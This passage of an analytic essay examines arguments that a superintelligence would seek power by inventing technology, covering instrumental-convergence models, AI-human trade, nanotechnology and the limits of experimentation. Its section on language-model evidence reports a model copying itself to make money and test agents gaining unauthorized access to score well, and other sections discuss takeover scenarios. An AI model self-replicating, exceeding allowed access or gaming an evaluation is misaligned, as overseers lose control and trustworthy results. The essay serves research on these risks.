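The comparison with upbringing has a weakness too, since it assumes that training will shape an AI system's values about as reliably as a decent childhood shapes a person's. Thorstad thinks a superintelligence would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. If Carlsmith is right that alignment is difficult, that is a reason to doubt Thorstad's claim.

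### Goals chosen at random

Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's final goals will be random, and asks what anyone could then predict about its choices.

In Gallow's model, each possible way the world could turn out has a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. The numbers are random in the sense that no outcome is likely to satisfy the agent more than any other, each number is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and learning some of the numbers reveals nothing about the rest. The outcomes include what the agent does, so an agent could want to calculate the digits of π and prefer not to interrupt its calculations to conquer others.

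Gallow proves that, for any two options, an agent with random goals is equally likely to prefer either one. If its only options were to seize power and to grow vegetables, it would have a 50% chance of preferring to seize power.

With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the best. Suppose an agent with random goals can choose A or B, each of which leads to one certain outcome, or C, which could lead to any of a vast number of outcomes. The value of C is an average over its outcomes, so the good and bad ones nearly cancel out and C is almost always middling. C is therefore best only when A and B are both worse than average, about a quarter of the time, while A and B are each best about three eighths of the time. More generally, if the values of outcomes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), such agents tend to favour options that leave less to chance.

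A tendency to avoid leaving things to chance doesn't clearly favour the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list and may count against some of them. An agent can't easily predict what it will choose once it has become more intelligent, or what a new technology will lead to. A plan to wipe out humanity might also leave a great deal to chance, because its result would depend on how people fought back.

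Gallow also finds that agents tend to favour choices that lead to more choices. For example, a game might offer ten prizes, one a day. Each day the agent can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If its goals are random, the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will probably wait.

This resembles Turner and colleagues' finding that most goals favour keeping options open. But Gallow shows that favouring open options isn't the same as tending to survive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random goals is more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices.

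One reader of the draft objected that Gallow compared the wrong things. Suppose an agent can make a million small changes to the world, or spend its first step improving its technology and then make 999,999 larger changes. Random goals are equally likely to favour either of two particular sequences of a million steps. Yet nearly all the best sequences might begin with the improvement, because larger changes bring more of the world within reach. Similarly, in the two-button example in the last section, shutdown is as likely to be better than outcome A as worse, yet most goals favour the other button.

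Gallow replied that more plans might begin with the improvement, but those plans might also leave more to chance, and Gallow couldn't tell which of these opposing effects would be larger. The reader then suggested a version in which everything is predictable and both kinds of agent have the same number of actions. This would remove both effects and leave only the advantage of making larger changes. The objection is convincing for such an environment, but it is less clear how far it applies to an unpredictable one. Gallow's results therefore don't rule out a strong tendency to acquire general-purpose tools when those tools work reliably.

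Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. Similarly, a superintelligence might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote itself to dancing the Macarena, without being likely to do either.

### Whether an agent would protect its goals

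Taking over the world would probably require an agent to pursue the same goal for a long time. Omohundro and Bostrom expect agents to protect their goals from change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to do this.

Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. Suppose an agent wants to prove theorems on Monday and drops that goal on Tuesday. On Monday it works on theorems, as its goal requires. When it stops on Tuesday, it isn't neglecting anything it wants, because it no longer has that goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to serve a goal it has at the time.

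The best reply is that an agent may have to decide beforehand whether its goals will change. Suppose an agent that wants to prove theorems can press a button on Monday that will rewrite its goals on Tuesday. On Monday it still wants to prove theorems, and pressing the button would make it less likely to prove them, so it has a reason not to press it.

Gallow's model supports this reply. Suppose an agent can either keep its present goals and then choose between outcomes A and B, or change its goals in a way that will make it choose B. If it cares only about A and B, then half the time it prefers A and has a reason to keep its goals, and half the time it prefers B and has no reason either way. If it also cares whether its goals change, it has three possibilities to compare. It can change its goals and get B, keep them and get A, or keep them and get B. If the values of these three are random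 in the same way, keeping its goals is the better choice two thirds of the time. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though the result covers only some kinds of decision.

The timing problem is therefore most convincing for goals that lapse or drift without any decision by the agent. Such changes would make very long projects less predictable, but they wouldn't stop an agent from seeking money or computing capacity for its current goal.

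### When more power is hard to define

Tarsney's doubts about how much instrumental convergence can predict come from a mathematical result. In the model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. The agent's goals are again random, and Tarsney assumes only that no outcome is favoured in advance, that no set of goals is ruled out and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

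If one situation offers every lottery (a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities) that another offers, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation also lets the agent improve on every lottery in the second, whatever the agent regards as an improvement, the agent is practically certain to choose it and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. More money or computing capacity might put an agent in roughly this position.

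Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can rank every situation and predict which one an agent would probably choose without further information about the agent's goals.

The proof uses two kinds of power. When there are four possible outcomes, the power to *exclude* lets the agent rule out one, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. The power to *promote* lets the agent raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the other three with 1/6. The table shows the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get from each power.

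| Agent | Power to exclude | Power to promote |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to exclude the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants to promote the one good outcome. Without knowing which kind is more common, we can't say whether a random agent would probably choose the power to exclude an outcome or the power to promote one.

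This problem becomes less important when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Such power lets an agent both exclude outcomes and promote them, so it would appeal to almost any agent that maximises expected utility, except those that already expect to do very well without it or would lose too much by seeking it. The theory predicts much less in a world with many powerful rivals, where no agent can hope for absolute power and trying to get it is dangerous.

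Premise 2 is more plausible if premises 3 and 4 are true. An agent that could invent technology far beyond anyone else's might have a real chance of near-absolute power, and so a stronger reason to seek it than an agent that could only compete with people and other AI systems on roughly equal terms. Objections to premises 3 and 4 therefore also count indirectly against premise 2.

Tarsney leaves two further questions open. The first is whether agents might intrinsically dislike seeking power, as many people dislike lying even when it would help them. If developers could reliably instil this aversion, the usefulness of power might not matter much. The second is whether gaining power means taking it from somebody else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so deferential that any one of them could change the order just by asking. Each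 of them has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way.

The limits on prediction have led some critics to reject the concept of instrumental convergence entirely. In the October essay *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that the concept has never been clearly defined and may be impossible to fix. Arepo also places it in a class of sweeping predictions, made before there was evidence, that have usually failed. Arepo thinks that even the most generous interpretation is a poor guide to how AI systems behave. Arepo, who claims no expertise in the field, wants to replace the concept with a framework based more closely on evidence.

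Tarsney's work provides the best reply to the charge of incoherence. Tarsney precisely defines three strengths of instrumental convergence and proves that some kinds of power meet each definition while others don't, which wouldn't be possible if the idea were incoherent. The complaint about prediction is harder to dismiss, since Tarsney's own theorem shows that the idea sometimes yields no predictions. Arepo is also right that people often move from "this would be useful" to "the system will do it" without noticing that these are different claims.

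### Evidence from language models

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of tests for instrumental goals in language models. The researchers wanted to compare models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human feedback, and they expected the first group to pursue instrumental goals more often. In one early case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself, which shows that a language model can pursue a standard instrumental goal without being asked to. A single case can't show how often this happens, or whether the model would persist if copying itself became difficult.

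Evidence now also comes from outside such tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents gained unauthorized access while trying to score well on an evaluation, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

Commentators disagree about what the HuggingFace hack means. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, describes it as what people worried about AI had predicted, on several levels. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) includes it in a review of the year since the book came out. Arepo, however, cites it as an example of people relying too heavily on instrumental convergence.

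The incident does support a modest version of Goal Pursuit, since the agents sought access as a means to a good score. It also counts against Thorstad's suggestion that language models are much less prone than simpler systems to exploit badly specified goals. GPT-4o could explain why an agent shouldn't pursue a goal at all costs, but more capable agents with a real task still went beyond what people had allowed.

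Evidence that AI agents seek access to finish a task provides much less support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because an agent may have no interest in that access once the task is over. To show a lasting ambition, researchers would need evidence that agents keep acquiring resources across unrelated tasks, save them for later use, or give up a good result now for more control later. They would also need to know how much agents would sacrifice for power, since an agent that takes an easy opportunity to gain it may not accept a serious risk of failure for a larger one.

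*Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) argues that training can also give a model a tendency to seek power for no good reason, rather than as a means to another goal. Reinforcement learning might reward power-seeking until it becomes something like a habit, or a model might take on the character of someone who seeks power. One test would be to make power useless for the task. An agent that wanted power only as a means should then stop seeking it, while one with a habit might continue.

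Taylor is particularly concerned about models with uneven abilities. A model might be excellent at hacking, where success is easy to check, but poor at judging whether a step would help a larger plan. It could then take dangerous actions to gain power even though its plan had no realistic chance of success. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from systems that seek power rationally, and recommends paying more attention to limiting what models can do.

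A system of this kind could do a lot of damage, but it fits the rest of the argument badly. Inventing a new technology and using it to gain power would take a long series of well-judged steps, and Taylor's models are poor at judging such steps.

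## New technology as a means to power

Premise 3 is that new technology is among the best means to power. An agent can also gain power by earning money, persuading people or buying existing machines, so the premise depends on how invention compares with such alternatives.

### Technological perfection

Bostrom's "technological perfection", the search for more efficient methods, can apply to software or physical work. A program might look for an algorithm that lets it think faster on the same computer, and an agent that builds things might look for methods that use less material and energy.

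An agent has to weigh these benefits against drawbacks, including the work of fitting a new technology in with existing equipment. The balance differs between agents. Mechanised looms produced cloth more efficiently, but the Luddite weavers expected the looms to make their skills obsolete, so they may have had good reason to oppose them. Bostrom therefore treats technological perfection as a convergent goal only if "better" means better for a particular agent in its social setting.

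The argument is strongest for a superintelligent *singleton*, an agent with no serious rivals that can decide policy for the whole world. Bostrom thinks it would have reason to perfect self-copying space probes and molecular nanotechnology, or some even better way of manufacturing things. But it might leave other technologies undeveloped because it had no use for them, they took too many resources, or one of its final goals or an earlier commitment ruled them out. A singleton that could later fall apart, such as a world government, might also avoid inventing weapons that are easy to make. And a singleton wouldn't need to join an arms race, which is one reason people develop technology now.

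Premise 3 is about general-purpose technologies, such as a cheap new source of energy, that would widen the range of outcomes an agent can bring about. Greater efficiency doesn't always bring this kind of power. A machine that makes paperclips from half the usual wire helps an agent that wants paperclips, but it hardly widens that range.

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence would want to push its technology to its physical limits. Better technology would help it gather resources, survive, prevent people from building a rival and stop depending on human suppliers. They expect it to start with inventions that it could deploy quickly and soon operate without people. At first it might hire people for small, separate tasks that wouldn't arouse suspicion. Later it might build factories that copy themselves across the floor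 of shallow seas.

This prediction assumes that some of the system's preferences are open-ended, so that no amount of resources would fully satisfy them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a system with between a hundred and ten million strange preferences, and a single open-ended one would be enough to give it a use for more resources. They also expect it to favour plans that are quick and likely to work. Research is often slow and uncertain, which gives the system a reason not to invent new technology unless it is very good at research or its existing tools would leave it in danger.

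### When research is worth the risk

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources, and each unit yields one unit of output. It can spend 30 units on research that has a 50% chance of tripling the yield of the remaining 70. Success would give it 210 units of output and failure would give it 70, so the average is 140. Without research it would get 100. If p is the chance of success, research pays on average whenever

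70 + 140p > 100,

which means whenever p is greater than about 21%.

The threshold is lower for an agent that starts with more. With 1,000 units, the same 30-unit project would triple the yield of the remaining 970, so it would raise the expected yield if its chance of success were above about 1.5%. Finding a better method can take the same amount of resources however widely the agent then uses it. Agents that are already powerful can therefore have the strongest reasons to do research.

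A modest goal removes an agent's incentive to gamble on research only when the agent already has enough to achieve that goal. An agent that needs only 90 units of output should not do the research, because it is certain to reach its goal without the research and would have only a 50% chance with it. But if the same agent started with 80 units, it would be certain to fall short without research. Spending 30 would leave it with 50, which success would turn into 150, so research would raise its chance of reaching the goal from zero to 50%.

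An open-ended goal doesn't settle the matter either, because agents can differ in their attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to put less and less value on each additional unit of resources. It suggests the utility function

u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx),

where x is the agent's wealth in dollars and α measures its aversion to risk. This function always rises with wealth but never exceeds 1.

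Suppose each unit of output in the example is worth a dollar and α is 0.01. The agent chooses to do the research because that gives it an average utility of 0.69, compared with 0.63 if it keeps its 100 units. If every quantity were ten times larger, it would refuse. With 1,000 units, its utility would already be so close to the maximum that failure would reduce it by about 19 times as much as success would increase it. An agent like this might pay for a better algorithm but turn down a project that could make it extremely powerful.

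Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train this attitude into four language models. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as though the description were always in its prompt. All four models could play the character when the description was in the prompt, but the two Gemma models learned it through training much more readily than the two Qwen models. In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to computing time and more weakly to human lives. The larger Gemma model was too cautious when a gamble was close to the break-even point.

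As a side effect, the training also made all four models more likely to choose immediate rewards. That might make a system less likely to pursue long research projects, but also less likely to cooperate over the long term. The tests mostly offered hypothetical payments, so they are weak evidence about what a system would do with a real chance to gain power.

Developers might not want systems with extreme goals. Crawford (2023) discusses an imaginary AI whose only goal is to keep a button pressed. Like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, it would keep using more resources, even whole stars, for tiny gains in certainty. Crawford points out that nobody has a commercial reason to build one, and that people will want systems that understand return on investment. This is a good objection to the button example, but a system that weighed return on investment would still do the research in the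 example above, since spending 30 units raises its average output by 40.

Crawford also describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek among boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to block the doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. Carlsmith treats this as evidence that AI agents can learn that controlling resources is useful. Crawford considers it weak evidence for power-seeking in general, because the agents didn't take the ramps until their opponents gave them a reason to. The agents also used only objects they found in the game, so the experiment is no evidence that they would invent new ones.

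### Trading or taking

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that systems no more capable than people might defeat humanity by quickly growing to rival it in numbers and resources. Such systems could persuade and hire people and use existing machines, without waiting for research that might not succeed.

An AI could also gain resources lawfully by trading what it invents. For example, it could discover a treatment for cancer and sell it for computing capacity, as a drug company sells medicines for money. This possibility supports premise 3 but makes it less alarming, because the AI would not be taking resources from anyone by force.

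*Risk-Averse AIs* suggests paying AI systems to cooperate. Suppose a system thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance of receiving a promised wage if it cooperates. If it values only the expected amount of resources it will get, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. With the utility function above and α at 0.01, a payment worth about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day, would be enough. But no wage would work if the system were more confident of a successful takeover than of being paid, and a new weapon could make it that confident.

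An AI system can't currently own the money it earns or enforce a contract. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this leaves a capable system with the wrong goals little reason to cooperate, since its owners would probably shut it down or change its goals even if it cooperated. They propose that the law let such systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems would then lose the profits of future trade if they fought.

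Salib and Goldstein use a calculation to show why fighting is wasteful. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each side would get 40% on average. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40% is better for both.

Trade could continue even if AI systems became better than people at every job, because of what economists call *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour would give up $500 in fees by spending half an hour on a tax return. The lawyer would save money by hiring an accountant who charges $300, even if the accountant took an hour. Salib and Goldstein apply this idea to an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers and which never has enough computing capacity. It might hire people to maintain its computers, so that it could use all its capacity on primes, and give them something like a vaccine formula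 in return.

Trading with people works for an AI only if paying them doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need computer chips to live, but they do need energy. If energy were the scarce resource, the AI could do better by taking the energy that keeps people alive than by trading with them. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end the energy shortage by inventing working fusion reactors, after which chips might become the scarce resource. In that case, new technology would give the AI a reason to go on trading.

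Critics reply that comparative advantage explains why people trade but not why the stronger side would leave the weaker side its property. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* points out that Europeans sometimes found Native Americans' land more profitable than their labour. A superintelligence might similarly get more from the sunlight that reaches the Earth than from anything people could make with it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that comparative advantage leads to trade only if something else already protects people.

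Supporters of this reply often say that people don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) considers the usual explanation, that ants have nothing people couldn't just take, broadly wrong. The comparison also has a weakness, because people can already negotiate with AI systems, which they can't do with ants.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think negotiation would protect people for long. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (If Anyone Builds It) compares human property rights in a world of superintelligences to mice legally owning a city where humans live. The humans would soon be in control despite the law. AI systems might respect one another's property and still take people's property, especially if they could inspect each other's programs to check which systems were trustworthy.

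Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more optimistic. The basic model is a game in which a superintelligence wants zinc that people own, and can either buy it or steal it. Stealing is its best option if nobody responds. But if people would lose less by punishing the theft than by ignoring it, they will punish it. The superintelligence can foresee this, so it buys the zinc.

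Thompson then removes people's advantages one at a time. If people can't punish a superintelligence but can move to a rival's territory, it has a reason not to take so much that they leave. If they have nowhere to go, a patient superintelligence still has a reason to let them keep some of what they make, because they will then produce more for it to take later. And if it has no long-term interest in them, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. Since nobody can steal goods that don't exist yet, the superintelligence may do better to pay for them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the superintelligence, they can't escape from it, and it cares little about the future.

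These arguments show that being stronger than people doesn't automatically make taking from them an AI's best plan. But the arguments hold only as long as people produce something the AI wants and can't get with fewer resources another way. If the AI invented machines that did all of people's work with fewer resources, it would lose nothing when people fled or stopped working.

Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation would break down with a powerful enough AI. They say that to ignore the costs of war, the AI would have to be able to invent and make extremely deadly weapons for almost nothing. The weapons would have to leave the world's resources intact and work before people could respond, even by destroying their own property. Such an AI would be far more capable than one that could merely win a war. The argument that AI agents would take resources by force therefore depends heavily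 on premise 4, that they will be able to invent and build such technology.

### Invention on human instruction

An AI with no interest in power could still invent something that people didn't understand, because people might ask it to. The engineers who used the processor in the first section might have asked for it themselves. They would only have needed to specify its speed and leave the design to the AI.

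People already delegate in this way. In Thompson's example, a lawyer asks a mechanic to fix a car that is making an odd noise. The lawyer could investigate the problem and specify every step of the repair, but that would defeat the purpose of hiring a mechanic. Delegating to a capable AI also saves effort, and the AI may find a method that nobody has tried.

Russell's story about a cure for cancer begins with a request of this kind. In the passage Thorstad quotes, the AI reads all the biomedical literature within hours and proposes millions of untested compounds that might work. The harm begins only when it gives everyone tumours to test the compounds. Without that step, people would still have millions of proposed drugs, possibly including some whose effects no chemist could explain.

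In this scenario, the AI doesn't have to hide anything or resist being switched off, and people can decide whether to use what it invents. But they might have strong reasons to use it, such as a disease they can't otherwise treat or a competitor who already uses it. A drug that cured cancer could also have an unintended harmful effect that appeared only years later. Premises 4 to 6 therefore matter even to someone who rejects premise 2.

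## How quickly AI could turn ideas into working technology

Premise 4 is that AI agents will be able to invent and build the technology that would bring them power. That requires coming up with an idea, testing by experiment whether it works, and manufacturing the result in useful quantities. An AI that was brilliant at coming up with ideas might still need years for the experiments and manufacturing.

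Decades can pass between an idea and a working technology. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity, while gunpowder could not. A rocket first reached space 41 years later. This example comes from *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that studies the progress of AI.

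Yudkowsky and Soares accept that faster thinking would not speed up all of this work equally. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an article on their book's website, they describe a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel time to 12 minutes, but choosing the groceries still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

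The same arithmetic applies to an invention. Suppose a project needs six years of thinking, three years of experiments and one year to build a factory. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as people would finish the thinking in about five hours, but the project would still take four years. This assumes the AI would run the same experiments, though a better thinker might need fewer of them or find quicker ones. The speedup from AI therefore depends largely on how much testing could be replaced by thinking.

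### Research that needs only computers

AI systems have advanced fastest where they can check their work on a computer, as in mathematics, where they recently proved famous conjectures. AI research suits them nearly as well, because most of its experiments consist of running programs.

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up this research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models.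 METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

Well-specified tasks are only part of research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

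This gap in present systems matters for premise 4 because inventors have to decide which problems are worth solving and notice when an unexpected result is important. But the premise is about future systems, which may not have it. The physical steps would remain even if the gap closed.

### Machines made of molecules

Molecular nanotechnology is the technology that people most often expect a superintelligence to build. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* (2022) defines it as producing complex systems from individually placed atoms or small molecules. Computer chips have tiny parts but don't qualify, because chip factories move atoms in bulk.

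Ordinary chemistry also works in bulk. Chemists mix molecules under suitable conditions and let them collide until they react. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to building with LEGO by shaking a bag of bricks. In *mechanosynthesis*, tiny machines would instead bring reactive molecules together at a chosen spot so that they bond only there.

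Eric Drexler worked out many of the details in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. One design in this style is a set of gears made from about 3,500 atoms, fewer than in a molecule of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Drexler also calculated that small factories could build copies of themselves, doubling in number every hour.

If mature nanotechnology worked, it could bring near-absolute power, which would make seeking power attractive to almost any agent. J. Storrs Hall and Robert Freitas separately estimated that it could rebuild every building, road, factory and vehicle in the United States in a week. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that developed it a few months before its rivals could destroy all of them, human or artificial.

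### What living cells prove

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines like these must be possible because living cells are full of them. A *ribosome* is a molecular machine that reads genetic instructions and joins small molecules called amino acids into proteins. Nearly identical ribosomes build the proteins of porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria. Algae are self-copying factories about a thousandth of a millimetre across that run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day.

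They also think that engineers could do much better than biology, partly because an engineer can change several things at once, while in evolution each small change has to be useful when it appears. This is why the nerve that runs from a giraffe's brain to its throat still goes all the way down the neck and back up, a route that made sense in its fish ancestors. And if an improvement needs five genes together, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 will have all five.

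The other reason is that proteins are weak. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between the carbon atoms in diamond. In 1998, Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell around a tiny pressure vessel of diamond or a similar crystal. Nobody has built one, but Freitas calculated that it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural cell of the same volume, and that enough of these cells would let someone hold their breath for about four hours.

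Cells prove that self-copying molecular factories are possible, but they are weaker evidence that such factories could be made of diamond. As Works in Progress points out, birds showed that heavy things could fly, but aeroplanes work on different principles, and machines that flap their wings like birds have never been nearly as good. Most materials that seem rigid are floppy at the scale of a few atoms, and a single cosmic ray could damage a machine in which every atom matters. Weak forces also have an advantage, because a machine that assembles things has to let go of them.

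Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an engineer needs only one design that works. They expect Freitas's cell to have flaws, but they think it very likely that something could carry oxygen far better than blood. Their argument is a good reason to think that some improvement on biology is possible, but it doesn't show how hard the improvement would be to find or whether anyone could make it with today's tools.

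### A route through proteins

In 1981, Drexler suggested designing proteins that could hold reactive molecules in exact positions. Engineers would use these proteins to build tougher machines that didn't need a cell's watery interior, and then use those machines to build better ones.

The first step toward generative nanotechnologies is designing proteins. For decades this was extremely difficult, because it was hard to find a chain of amino acids that would fold into a desired shape. AI has made it easier, since AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and other AI models design new ones. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler concludes that progress is possible again after 40 disappointing years, but that the path is still long, with several more generations of materials and devices to come after proteins.

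Some of the newest evidence on the first step comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which appeared in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model designed the shapes of small proteins that were meant to *bind*, or attach themselves, to one of five target proteins. It did this by reasoning and writing ordinary computer code. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test, and a protein company called Onava tested them in the laboratory. In a second round, the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), gives these results:

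| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound their target |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (11%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Altered fragments of five antibodies used as medicines | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The 11% is below the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The comparison is rough because success depends heavily on the target. Of the 35 successes, 18 were for one target and one was for another, according to a Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). Besides binding to its target, a useful drug must leave other molecules alone, stay intact, have the right effect in the body and be safe.

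OpenAI's most advanced internal model scored 43.7% on a design test run entirely on a computer, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* says computer-only tests of protein models are "often of limited value" because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

A success rate of 11% is still more helpful than it sounds. If each design has an 11% chance of working, independently of the others, a batch of 40 has about a 99% chance of including one that works. For a machine with ten such parts, testing 40 designs for each part side by side, or 400 in all, would have about a 91% chance of finding a working version of every part. If engineers could test only the complete machine, a single design would have about a one in four billion chance of working. The speed of development therefore depends a lot on whether engineers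 can test the parts of a new technology separately. Even if they can, the parts would still have to work together.

### How much simulation can replace

An AI could skip many of these tests if it could simulate its designs accurately. Quantum mechanics describes how atoms bond, but nobody can solve its equations exactly for anything as large as a machine, so chemists use approximations. Good ones can take days or weeks to run even on a supercomputer, and they need much more computation as the number of atoms grows.

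The Nanofactory Collaboration ran into this problem. The group, whose leading members were Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, set out in the early 2000s to build a self-copying factory from diamond-like materials. One of its studies simulated a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface, but pulling the tool away could pull the atoms off again. In the simulations, a tool with silicon in its tip failed every time, and one with germanium failed four times out of five. In a later, more advanced simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. Without an experiment, it was hard to know which result to trust.

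Drexler thinks existing software can easily model the machinery required. The software uses *molecular dynamics*, which calculates each atom's motion from the forces on it, usually with simplified formulas for those forces. His claim is more convincing for a gear that turns without changing its structure than for mechanosynthesis. The essential step in mechanosynthesis is forming or breaking a bond, which is where simplified formulas are least reliable.

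Engineers can choose designs that are easy to predict. Drexler analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because, in 1992, they were easier to analyse than electronic ones at the same scale. Freitas calculated that a pressure vessel could withstand 100,000 atmospheres and planned to fill it to only 1,000, so the calculation could be badly wrong without the vessel bursting. An AI would need to find only one machine whose behaviour it could predict well enough.

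AI can also learn shortcuts from data, as AlphaFold did. But AlphaFold learned from a huge collection of protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and nobody has a similar collection for diamond machines. An AI would first have to gather that data by doing experiments.

### Faster experiments

The Nanofactory Collaboration's only experimental team, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, started work on diamond in 2008. After ten months it had a few blurry images of the surface. Without clear images, the team couldn't have told whether it had placed an atom correctly. Whenever the tip of the microscope lost its shape, the researchers had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it and bring it back. They switched to silicon, which is easier to work with, and flipped a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration had planned to have nanofactories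 on sale by 2030. It seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon atoms on diamond.

The calculations about the best tool were of little use when nobody could see the surface. People rarely foresee this sort of obstacle without trying the experiment. But ten months of work by one small team is weak evidence about what thousands of capable AI systems could do with good equipment, and Drexler's route doesn't begin with diamond.

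Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways an AI could spend less time waiting for test results. It might realise that old data already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It could run many tests at once, even if the results were hard to disentangle, because it could easily do the extra thinking. It could also prepare for several possible answers and skip the test. They point out that engineers already work this way when trials are expensive. The designers of a space probe, for example, try to get everything right before launch, rather than fixing what breaks after release as software developers do.

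Tests can run in parallel only when they don't depend on each other's results. Two hundred tests that take a week each would take nearly four years in sequence and one week in parallel. If they had to run in ten rounds, each depending on the one before, they would take at least ten weeks, however many laboratories took part. An AI that got the design nearly right at the start would need fewer rounds, which is probably the most important advantage better thinking could bring.

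Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, whose planners expected it to take 15 years. The researchers kept improving their methods, mapped most of the genome in the last two years and finished two years early. This shows that better methods can greatly speed up a particular task, but also that a project may spend most of its time developing them.

Their other example is Einstein's theory of general relativity. Astronomers tested it during the 1919 solar eclipse, but careful thinkers already had good evidence, because the theory explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not. A superintelligence might well get more from existing data than people do. But planets follow a few simple laws, and astronomers had observed them for centuries. A contaminated sample or a microscope tip that sticks to a surface may leave no trace in any existing data.

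An AI would also need people or machines to do the experiments. People would order parts, prepare samples and maintain equipment at human speed, and they would first have to build any automated laboratory. The usual answer is that people could follow the AI's instructions, and that a large workforce might build an automated laboratory in a year or two. That is possible if a company or government cooperates, but it would be much harder in secret.

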